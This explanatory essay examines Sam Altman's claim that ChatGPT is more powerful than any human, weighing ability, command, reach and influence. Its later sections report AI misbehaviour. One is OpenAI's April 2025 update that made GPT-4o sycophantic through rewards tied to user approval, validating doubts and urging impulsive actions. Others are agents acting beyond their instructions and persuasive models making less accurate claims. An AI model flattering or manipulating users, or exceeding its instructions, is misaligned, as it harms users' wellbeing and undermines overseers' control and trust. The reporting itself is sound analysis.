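# Sam Altman's claim that ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived

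## What did Altman write, and in what context?

*The Gentle Singularity* is a short essay by Sam Altman about where artificial intelligence is heading. Altman runs OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and he posted the essay on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. News outlets immediately picked out the sentence that opens the fifth paragraph: "In some big sense, ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ..."

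ChatGPT is a product that takes a request in ordinary language and replies with text, computer code or a picture. OpenAI changes the models (the programs that produce the answers) over time, so the ChatGPT of December 2026 runs on largely different models from the ChatGPT of June 2025.

The Washington Times (2025), which covered the essay the next day, found it notable that Altman had used his own blog and social media accounts rather than OpenAI's website. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?*, a 2026 article in Ars Technica, put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000.

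Altman supports the claim by pointing to how many people rely on ChatGPT. Someone who reads the claim on its own will probably think he means that ChatGPT is more intelligent than any human.

### The paragraph, clause by clause

The paragraph is two sentences long, and the first makes the claim, qualified by "in some big sense". By writing "some", Altman concedes that the claim would fail in other senses of "powerful", and he never names the one he has in mind. He adds "big" to ask the reader not to treat the claim as a technicality. Finding one sense in which the claim is false therefore doesn't refute it, but nobody can confirm it either until somebody specifies the sense.

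Altman's claim is narrower than it sounds because it compares ChatGPT with any individual person, whether an emperor, a prophet or a scientist, and not with a government, a company or humanity as a whole.

Altman supports the claim by writing that hundreds of millions of people "rely on it every day and for increasingly ...". "Rely" is stronger than "use", since it implies that people would miss ChatGPT if it were gone. The number of people is the only quantity in his paragraph, and he gives no source for it. He mentions no exam result, scientific discovery or contest that ChatGPT won against a person there.

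In the remaining clauses, Altman draws two consequences from that quantity, one good and one bad. The good one is that "a small new capability can create a hugely positive impact". If 300 million people used the chatbot on a given day, to take a made-up number, an improvement that saved each of them one minute would free five million hours in total, although hardly any user would notice the difference.

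Altman warns that, in the same way, "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of harm. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does and what its makers or users want it to do. A fault that seriously harms one person in 100,000 would probably never show up in a human adviser's work, but with the same 300 million users it would hurt 3,000 people a day until someone found it.

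Near the end of the essay, Altman gives a more demanding definition of alignment than the usual one. He says an aligned system acts towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed. He writes that its algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling and understand their short-term preferences very well, but exploit something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. By this definition, a chatbot could please all its users every day and still be misaligned. The feed also illustrates the fifth paragraph well, because it does only slight damage to any one person on any one evening.

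The paragraph is as much a warning as a boast. Altman's clause on harm is longer than his clause on benefit, and it is the only one that explicitly multiplies a small change by the number of users.

Altman returned to the worry four months later in a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He said most people who think about AI safety fear either a bad person who uses AI to do harm or an AI that sets out to take over. He found a third possibility scarier, in which AI models "accidentally take over the world". The whole world talks to one model, the model keeps learning from the world, and it "subtly convinces you of something" without any intention behind it. Cowen answered that in his experience as a professor people are pretty hard to persuade. "I hope you're right," said Altman. This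 scenario requires an enormous audience, as does the argument in the fifth paragraph, but the model need not be cleverer than the people it talks to.

### The rest of the essay

The title and opening lines use terms from a long-running debate about the future of AI. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI drives change faster than people can predict or control. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising the word in a 2005 book. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans to merge with computers around 2045. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people in the field disagree about whether it would last years or days.

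Altman begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so the metaphor means a change that nobody can now undo. He places superintelligence itself in the near future, writing that humanity is "close to building" it.

Altman offers only modest evidence for a takeoff. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, notes that the term usually refers to the moment when AI begins to improve itself, but that Altman made clear he meant researchers using AI tools to build better AI, not yet fully automated self-improvement. Altman calls this use of AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and adds that scientists already report being two or three times more productive than before. Kahn puts him in the slow, "or at least, slowish", takeoff camp.

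These words have no fixed thresholds, and Altman used them loosely in later remarks. After describing humanity as past the horizon, he told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In December 2026 he put the singularity in the future, telling another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

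The argument of the essay is that all this will be enormous and will feel fairly ordinary. Altman holds that the least likely part of the work is done, because the insights that led to "systems like GPT-4 and o3" will carry the field very far. GPT-4 is the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The company was still testing o3 at the turn of 2025, and Fortune (2025) described it as one of a new series of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. From there Altman sketches a timetable:

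- 2025 has already brought agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, that can do "real cognitive work" such as writing code.
- 2026 will likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights".
- 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the physical world.

Altman then predicts several self-reinforcing loops. AI speeds up AI research, profits pay for more data centres, and the first million humanoid robots help to build the rest. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" by the 2030s. Whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. The singularity is "gentle" in his account because people get used to the changes, and because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". They will go on loving their families and swimming in lakes,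 and will soon take each marvel for granted.

Near the end, Altman discusses what could go wrong and proposes that developers solve the alignment problem first, though he does not say how anyone would know it was solved. He says they should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available, and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He also wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets, and wants the conversation about those bounds to start soon.

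Altman has since added limits on AI's capabilities to the plan in his essay. In June 2025 he wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human-level intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. A week later, Sanders reports, Altman said that limits on self-improving AI seemed more important to him than making sure everybody gets to use the models first.

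### How the sentence changed in retelling

heise online's *Altman*, a short item on a German technology news site, drops the qualifier "in some big sense" from Altman's claim. Its headline, translated into English, gives Altman's name followed by "ChatGPT is more powerful than any human who has ever lived", and its first line repeats the claim without the qualifier. The article mentions the hundreds of millions of users but leaves out Altman's warning about misalignment. It also makes two smaller errors, changing "abundant" intelligence to infinite intelligence and his first million robots to the first hundred, which make his scheme sound much wilder than it was.

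The Washington Times was more careful. It printed the whole paragraph, including the part about harm, and wrote that ChatGPT was more powerful "in certain respects", which is a fair but slightly weaker paraphrase. But it dropped another hedge from two paragraphs earlier, where Altman writes that "we have recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways". The newspaper wrote only that AI makers have built systems that are smarter than people.

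Other outlets kept the quotation intact but misreported other things Altman wrote. The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* says that for Altman superintelligence "has already arrived", although he wrote that humanity was close to building it. A few paragraphs later, the article quotes the sentence about power with its qualifier. AI News (2025) also opens with Altman declaring that the era of superintelligence has begun, and it moves his dates for agents and novel insights back by a year. But AI News is the most accurate of these outlets on the paragraph that contains the sentence. It takes the sentence to mean that such systems "already wield enormous influence" and that minor flaws could do widespread harm across so many users, which is close to what Altman wrote.

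Altman wrote that AI systems in general are smarter than people "in many ways", and that ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. Because the two remarks are only two paragraphs apart, a hurried reader can easily combine them into a claim Altman did not make, that ChatGPT is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

Altman's other statements from 2025 also count against the merged version. In January, when rumours spread that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Fortune defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, he told his followers to cut their expectations by "100x" and said the company had not built it. In the June essay he speaks of having "something close to AGI", which is an odd way to describe a machine that outperforms everyone who ever lived. In September he was still predicting what he announces in June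 in the merged version. Fortune (2025) reported that he told the German newspaper Die Welt that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, but that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do".

The people who retold the claim have one good excuse, which is that Altman used "powerful" in two senses within one short essay without telling his readers. Further down, where he describes the rush to build data centres, he writes of "these increasingly-powerful AI systems". There the word can hardly refer to the number of people who rely on the systems, and has its usual industry meaning of "capable".

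## What could "more powerful" mean, and was it true?

People call things powerful for at least four reasons, and ChatGPT does better on some than on others:

- Ability is what a person or system can accomplish when someone sets it a task. A chess champion has plenty and may have no other kind of power.
- Command is getting others to do what one wants, even against resistance. A general has it over an army.
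- Reach is how many people use or hear something, and how often. A television weather forecast has a lot of it.
- Influence is the change that something makes in what people believe or do, whether or not anyone intends it. A novel can have it long after the author has died.

Scholars have argued for decades about the difference between ability and command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes one camp that treats power as a capacity to act ("power to") and another that treats it as a hold on other people ("power over"). The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes belonged to the first camp, defining a person's power as the means at hand to get some future good. Others consider power over people to be one kind of ability. Whichever camp is right, a system could have enormous ability and no command over people.

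### Ability

The claim would be trivial if a single ability were enough, since a pocket calculator does long division better than anyone who has ever lived. ChatGPT differs from the calculator in its breadth, because it can work in more subjects than any one person knows. Showing how it compares with the best person in each subject requires separate evidence.

ChatGPT already had the breadth in June 2025. Two months after the essay, the interviewer Cleo Abram reminded Altman that the ageing GPT-4 could outscore 90% of people on three American admissions tests and pass exams for programmers, sommeliers and doctors. It is hard to think of a person with that record. But in The Singju Post's (2025) transcript of the conversation, Altman said that a system that can do all that still "clearly does not replicate a lot of what humans are good at doing".

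The models' peak ability was much lower than their breadth suggested. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on visual puzzles a month before Altman posted his essay. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and each is different, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The researchers tried candidate puzzles on 407 people from many walks of life and kept only those that at least two people had solved. People succeeded in about three-quarters of their attempts at the final puzzles and typically took two or three minutes.

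OpenAI's o3, one of the two models that the essay names, scored 3%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. Members of the public with no special training, who were paid $115 to $150 plus $5 a puzzle, did better. So if "powerful" means able to outdo any human at any mental task, the claim was false in June 2025.

Earlier results on the same test show why ChatGPT should be judged separately from OpenAI's unreleased models. On the previous edition, a preview version of o3 scored 88% in private testing, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI then released scored 53% at its medium setting.

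Altman himself described the limits of AI systems in terms of task length, telling Abram that they were "superhuman on one minute tasks" but had a long way to go to thousand-hour ones. At school he had spent ages programming the game Snake on a graphing calculator, and an early copy of GPT-5, the model he was launching that week, made a version in seven seconds. He used mathematics to measure progress on longer tasks. A year earlier, he said, the models could handle competition problems that take a professional seconds to a few minutes. By that summer OpenAI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a great mathematician might need an hour and a half per problem, though some human contestants scored higher. He guessed that a significant new theorem might take a top person a thousand hours.

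OpenAI's models passed that mark 14 months later. In October 2026, the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented the models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A ChatGPT user could not necessarily have obtained a proof that OpenAI's models produced, because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they release. The evidence for ChatGPT itself is less direct but points the same way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model for ChatGPT's paying subscribers, reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The announcement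 lists four paid plans and does not mention free users, so most people may not be using the version of ChatGPT that can do this.

The puzzles that defeated o3 are now easy for its successors. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects, scored 95.8%, according to the organisers' results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Solving them no longer takes a company of OpenAI's size. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the annual contest with programs that run offline, and that the winning score rose to 91.25% from 24.03% a year earlier.

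A newer edition of the test places the solver in small interactive worlds without stating the rules or the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, so some of a model's apparent ability depends on the software around it.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" for $20 a month. "Some domains" seems about right, because the claim about peak ability has become defensible in mathematics, but the same model is poor at some everyday skills. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in a newsletter, found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He describes it as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative.

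Physical work is another limit. In August 2025 Altman assumed that GPT-5 "can't do things in the physical world". Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in simulation by giving language models control of a humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a language model, but less reliable than an employer would expect a human helper to be.

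ChatGPT is also not clearly the most capable AI. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first for robotics and for one test of scientific research work, but second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Altman meant capability, his claim now applies equally well to at least one competitor.

"Who has ever lived" also includes the dead, and no benchmark compares ChatGPT with them. Abram came closest to such a comparison by asking Altman when an AI that knew only the physics of 1899 would come up with general relativity. He gave no date. He suspected that for much of science it is "not enough to just think harder" about existing data, and that big advances would also need new instruments and experiments. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not answer her question, because a proof needs no new measurements.

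### Command

The classic definition of power over other people comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He defines power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the reason. Weber found this too broad to be precise, because almost any quality might give someone such power, so he added a narrower concept, imperative control, which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command. He explicitly excludes influence gained through sexual attractiveness or through skill in sport or discussion. In Weber's terms, a chatbot that wins an argument would have influence but not imperative control.

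The American political scientist Robert Dahl gives a definition that is easier to measure in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and ordering every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would credit him with power, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who directs drivers off their usual route does have power over them.

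Dahl turns this into a simple subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act, and M is how much power A has over B in that matter. In one of his examples, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99% and M is 0.98.

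By this measure, a user who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe and then makes soup has not obeyed anyone. The recipe may have influenced which soup they made, though, and Dahl would count that as power, because he uses "power" and "influence" interchangeably and his measure does not depend on intent. Weber's definition is stricter, since it requires a will that someone is resisting.

If "powerful" means able to command people, Altman's claim is false, because his comparison includes rulers. Dahl takes it as agreed that Stalin was more powerful than Roosevelt in a great many ways. People knew that Stalin could conscript them, seize their farms and send them to labour camps. In matters of life and death, his M, Dahl's measure of the amount of power, came close to 1. ChatGPT has no army, courts or treasury, and users can ignore advice they dislike. Its closest equivalent to a sanction is refusing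 to answer, and Altman has pointed out that people can find some of what it withholds on Google.

Weber adds that rulers normally need a staff. Even a Bedouin chief who takes a levy from passing caravans relies on followers to enforce it. ChatGPT resembles the staff more than the chief. GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, but it does these things on the user's authority.

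Altman described the systems in much the same way in September 2025, when the television host Tucker Carlson asked him whether they were alive. "They don't do anything unless you ask," he replied, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025), and he denied that they had any "sense of agency or autonomy". OpenAI has since disclosed cases in which its agents acted beyond their instructions. That makes his remark look too confident, and such agents could do serious harm. But acting beyond instructions does not give an agent command over people, which requires that they obey it. If "powerful" means able to command people, Altman's claim was false in June 2025 and still is.

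### Whose power is it?

Dahl would probably have objected to Altman's sentence before considering any evidence, because he treats power as a relation among people. The actors he allows are individuals, groups, offices, governments and other "human aggregates". OpenAI fits that list, but ChatGPT would instead count as what Dahl calls a base of power, a resource such as a president's veto or personal charm that is "inert, passive" until an actor exploits it.

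Both users and OpenAI can exploit ChatGPT's power. Users can write software they could not have written before, or get answers that once required a specialist. OpenAI decides how the model behaves towards all of them, and has written rules for which questions it should answer, which it should refuse and what it should do by default. Altman told Carlson that the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers, and that he was the person to hold accountable for the decisions because he or the board could overrule them.

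Carlson said that if the technology was going to have more power than people, Altman would have "more power than any living person". Altman answered that he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies. He now expected "a huge up leveling", in which everybody who adopts the technology becomes much more powerful, and that scared him far less.

His reply is about people's ability, whereas Carlson's question was about power over others. Everyone's ability can rise at once, as it did when people learned to read, but one person can gain power over others only if those others lose some. Billions of people could become more productive while a single company sets the rules for the tool they all use. Cooperman (2025), in *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, was not reassured either, and quotes a remark of Altman's that counts against him. When the comedian Theo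 Von asked him about AI and politics, Altman said that OpenAI could make the model favour one candidate over another: "I mean, we don't, but we totally could."

OpenAI cannot order its users to do anything, and anyone who distrusts its rules can switch to a rival that is about as good. Weber did not count even a monopolist's ability to dictate terms as authority in itself, and OpenAI has no monopoly. But it can slightly change the advice that a vast number of people receive, all at once. Altman told Carlson that he didn't worry much about getting the big moral decisions wrong, and that he lost the most sleep over "the very small decisions we make" about how a model behaves. The essay expresses the same worry about small misalignments, but here Altman says that OpenAI makes the decisions.

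Dahl's article explains why it is hard to rank that kind of power against a ruler's. Dahl could get each of ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam almost without fail. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl asks who has more power and concludes that the question has no answer, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the size of the change into one scale. It is even harder to compare a tyrant who controls nearly everything in the lives of a few million people with a company that may change the behaviour of a billion people by a fraction of a per cent.

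## How much influence does ChatGPT have on the people who use it?

Altman bases his claim on the number of people who rely on ChatGPT. That is a measure of reach, which is fairly easy to establish. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what those people would have believed or done without ChatGPT.

### Did hundreds of millions use it every day?

OpenAI usually reports weekly users, meaning people who used ChatGPT at least once in seven days. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, gave the figures closest in date to Altman's essay, which were 500 million at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August (quoted in Willison, 2025). If growth was steady in between, ChatGPT had a little over 600 million weekly users when Altman posted the essay. Altman gave a looser figure in April 2025, when he told a TED interviewer that "something like 10% of the world uses our systems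 a lot". Fortune (2025) converted this to about 800 million people.

A weekly count cannot confirm the words "every day". If each of 600 million people opened ChatGPT on only one day a week, it would average about 86 million users a day. OpenAI does not seem to have published a daily count for June 2025, so the evidence is indirect. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower that the mobile app had about 392 million daily users in December 2025, or 43.5% of its monthly users. Daily users must make up at least as large a share of weekly users, because everyone who uses the app in a given week also counts as a user for the month. If the same held in June, and for people on computers as well, 600 million weekly users would mean at least 260 million a day.

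Altman's "hundreds of millions" was probably right, though barely, and almost certainly right by the end of the year. The total has roughly doubled since the essay. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* attributes them all to ChatGPT, but OpenAI reported the number as a total for its products.

The number of messages is better documented. OpenAI confirmed a July 2025 report that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. That is about 29,000 a second.

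### What people rely on it for

"Increasingly important tasks" is the vaguer half of Altman's sentence. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on it. The team was largely OpenAI economists, joined by David Deming of Harvard, and had data that no outsider could get. It used software to sort a large sample of conversations by purpose, so no researcher had to read them. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work, and three topics (practical guidance, looking things up, and writing) made up nearly 80% of conversations.

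Most of this use is mundane. In Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), Deming's example of practical guidance is a 65-year-old with a sore hamstring who wants stretches. Much of the "writing" is cutting 1,000 words to 800 or translating a text. Deming thought the results were a good story, but "probably a disappointment if you think this thing is taking over the world".

Still, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as "Asking", meaning requests for information or advice, rather than giving the model a task or expressing something. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 1.2 billion such requests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. That sample leaves out people who signed up and then sent nothing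 for four weeks, so it describes those who kept using ChatGPT.

Users' reliance is clearest when a company takes something away. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a less sycophantic one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that some users complained they had lost a friend. Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users felt that way, and many of them could presumably have found the information they wanted elsewhere.

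### A small fault, multiplied

The message count shows how many answers the small misalignments Altman warns about could affect. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a fault that spoils one answer in 10,000 produces 250,000 faulty answers daily. A human adviser who holds 50 conversations every day for 50 years has about 910,000 conversations, and the same fault would spoil 91 of them. ChatGPT receives that many messages in about half a minute. A conversation usually takes several messages, but even at ten per conversation, ChatGPT would match the adviser's total in a little over five minutes.

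A fault in ChatGPT can affect everyone who asks the same kind of question, and asking ChatGPT again may not help. In this respect it differs even from a whole profession, such as medicine. The world's doctors also talk to an enormous number of people every day, and they make plenty of mistakes. But they make different mistakes, so a patient can often catch one doctor's error by asking another.

ChatGPT's error rate is also higher than one in 10,000 on some subjects. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which asked seven chatbots about voting logistics in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Across all seven, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. ChatGPT got one in ten wrong, which is a thousand times the rate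 in the example above. A wrong date can keep somebody from voting.

The test does not measure how many people lost a vote. Some voters will have checked the date on an official website, and others would have got it wrong without a chatbot. Multiplying the error rate by the size of the audience gives the number of wrong answers, which is only an upper limit on the number of people misled.

### The update of April 2025

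Six weeks before Altman posted the essay, OpenAI ran into the problem he describes in it. The company updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

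The flattery resulted from how OpenAI rewarded the model during training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. People tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

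The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the model.

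The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully withdrawn about five days after its first release.

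Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. It remained in use through the spring and early summer, including the day Altman posted his essay.

Some people came to believe extraordinary things in those months. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious evidence of influence on individuals, but they do not show how common it was. An update that lasted five days cannot have caused most of them.

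OpenAI later looked for the problem in a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which came to 560,000 people given ChatGPT's audience at the time. Many of them may have been ill already. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but that may be because lonely or distressed people use it more.

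The episode supports Altman's paragraph better than anything in the essay does. A change that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle reached an audience of 500 million weekly users within two days, and the company concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". But users also influenced ChatGPT. They had taught the model to flatter them by rewarding flattery, and they forced OpenAI to withdraw the update.

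### Can it change people's minds?

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think. To find out whether a chatbot can move them somewhere else, researchers need a control group.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, Science) is the largest such study to date. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model had instructions to argue for a position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The most persuasive set-up, which combined every technique that had worked, moved people by about 16 points on average compared with the control group, a large effect for one conversation. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

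The researchers also compared what makes some models more persuasive than others. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Models became more persuasive by making more factual claims, but their claims became less accurate as they did so.

These results are evidence against Tyler Cowen's claim, made to Altman, that people are pretty hard to persuade. They also suggest that Altman was right to worry about design choices. In August 2025 he told Cleo Abram that a single researcher could make a small tweak to how ChatGPT talks to everybody, and that this was an enormous amount of power for one person. He told Tucker Carlson that he loses the most sleep over small decisions of this kind.

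Multiplying 16 points by a billion users doesn't give ChatGPT's total influence, because the experiments differed from ordinary use. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Most people use ChatGPT for something else, and nobody has told it to campaign. Outside an experiment, they also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. Even if someone's opinion changes, their vote may not, and if ChatGPT moves equal numbers of voters left and right, the election result stays the same.

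The experiments could also miss gradual influence, because they measure one conversation on one issue, whereas ChatGPT's regular users come back for months. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts their average time in the app at 17 minutes a day. The accidental persuasion that Altman described to Cowen would be slow, perhaps slightly changing which remedies people try or which words they use. Measuring it would require a comparable group of people who do not use ChatGPT and do not read, work with or live with anyone who does, and such a group gets harder to find every year.

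Robert Dahl's subtraction has the same problem, because OpenAI's records cover only what people do with ChatGPT, not what they would have done without it. The difference may have been very large for the recruiter in Toronto, but it is probably close to zero for the hamstring stretches, since a search engine would have found much the same exercises.

### Search engines, feeds and prophets

If reach is enough to make something more powerful than any human, Google and Facebook were that powerful before ChatGPT. Google said in March 2025 that people made more than five trillion searches a year. That is about 14 billion a day, over five times the number of daily ChatGPT messages that summer. Facebook had more than two billion daily users by the end of 2023. ChatGPT has grown faster than Google did, reaching a billion messages a day in less than two years, while Google took eight years to reach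 a billion searches a day. But ChatGPT was still the smaller service when Altman wrote.

This objection makes Altman's claim less remarkable but not false, since several products can each be more powerful than any person. By the same argument, a search engine had passed every human years earlier, and hardly anyone described it that way. Tap water would qualify too, because billions of people rely on it daily for more important tasks than most of those they bring to ChatGPT, and a small fault in the supply can hurt a whole city.

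Unlike the waterworks, ChatGPT can change people's opinions, and it may have more influence per question than a search engine, though no study has compared the two across everything people ask. A search engine traditionally offered a page of links and left people to choose among them, while ChatGPT, as Deming puts it, "just gives you the answer". It can also answer follow-up questions, and in the persuasion experiments, conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. Social media feeds are a closer rival in influence. They determine what billions of people see without anyone asking for it, and Altman uses them in his essay as his example of a misaligned system.

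In audience size, some historical figures come closer to ChatGPT than living people do. Roughly 600 million people are thought to have watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon, about as many as used ChatGPT in a week of June 2025. But they watched him for one night, and he could not answer them. No person has ever replied individually to hundreds of millions of people in a day, as ChatGPT does.

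Jesus and Muhammad probably each spoke to fewer people in a lifetime than ChatGPT answers in a minute. Yet Christianity and Islam each have around two billion followers today, and for well over a thousand years they have shaped whom people marry, what they eat and how they bury their dead. Among rulers, Napoleon issued a civil code that is still the basis of French private law more than two centuries later.

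Altman could reply that these men owe most of their influence to followers, churches and courts that carried on after them. That is true, but ChatGPT also depends on other people. Millions wrote the text it learned from, and thousands of employees maintain it. ChatGPT easily reaches more people than any of these men did directly while alive. But if the comparison includes everything that followed, then in June 2025 Altman was comparing a product two and a half years old with influence that had already lasted for centuries.

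## Was the claim hype?

A claim is hype if it goes beyond the evidence for it and the person making it gains when others believe it. Both conditions are needed, because an honest salesman gains from claims that his evidence supports, and someone with nothing to sell can exaggerate out of enthusiasm.

Altman certainly stood to gain from the claim. The Washington Times wrote that he had "a large financial incentive in hyping the expectations" for OpenAI's future products. Its main example was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would keep more of its profit once it built AGI or passed a profit threshold, and the two companies had privately tied the definition of AGI to $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's revenue was then running at $10 billion a year, so a blog post could hardly have brought that payout closer.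 Altman had a more ordinary interest in the claim, because OpenAI needs customers, staff and investors, and a product of historic importance attracts them.

Altman's record on expectations is mixed. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* that he wrote on his blog in January 2025 that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Teasers from OpenAI employees then helped feed a rumour that the company had already built AGI. When Altman asked fans to cut their expectations, he complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again". The Washington Times saw this as part of a habit of making major predictions on his blog and toning them down later. The correction counts in his favour, since he could have let a flattering rumour spread. But the rumour had AGI arriving within a month, so letting it spread would soon have embarrassed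 OpenAI.

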